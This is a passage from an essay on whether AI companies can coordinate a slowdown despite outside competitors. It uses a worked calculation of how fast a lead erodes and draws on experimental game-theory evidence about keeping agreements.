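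Even if a group of developers cooperates, competitors outside it limit how much the group can slow down. Sacks argues that a slowdown lets less cautious adversaries catch up. Amodei partly agrees, writing that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers.

Suppose the companies are eight months ahead of an outsider and slow to half speed, while the outsider continues at full speed. They lose half a month of their lead every month, so the outsider catches up after 16 months. If they slow by only a quarter, the outsider takes 32 months to catch up. An outsider that depends on copying the leaders would slow down too, so the lead would last longer.

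The hardest problem for reciprocity is that one developer might win permanently, leaving its rivals unable to retaliate. Hunter Ash makes this argument about superintelligence, and Tan doubts that even a shared catastrophe would stop a race already under way. The nearest laboratory evidence comes from games with a known last round. Most of the students at Brown who had talked face to face kept their agreement even in that round, and the few who broke it cost their groups only some money. If one company can win the AI race outright, a single defector could gain a permanent lead over everyone else.
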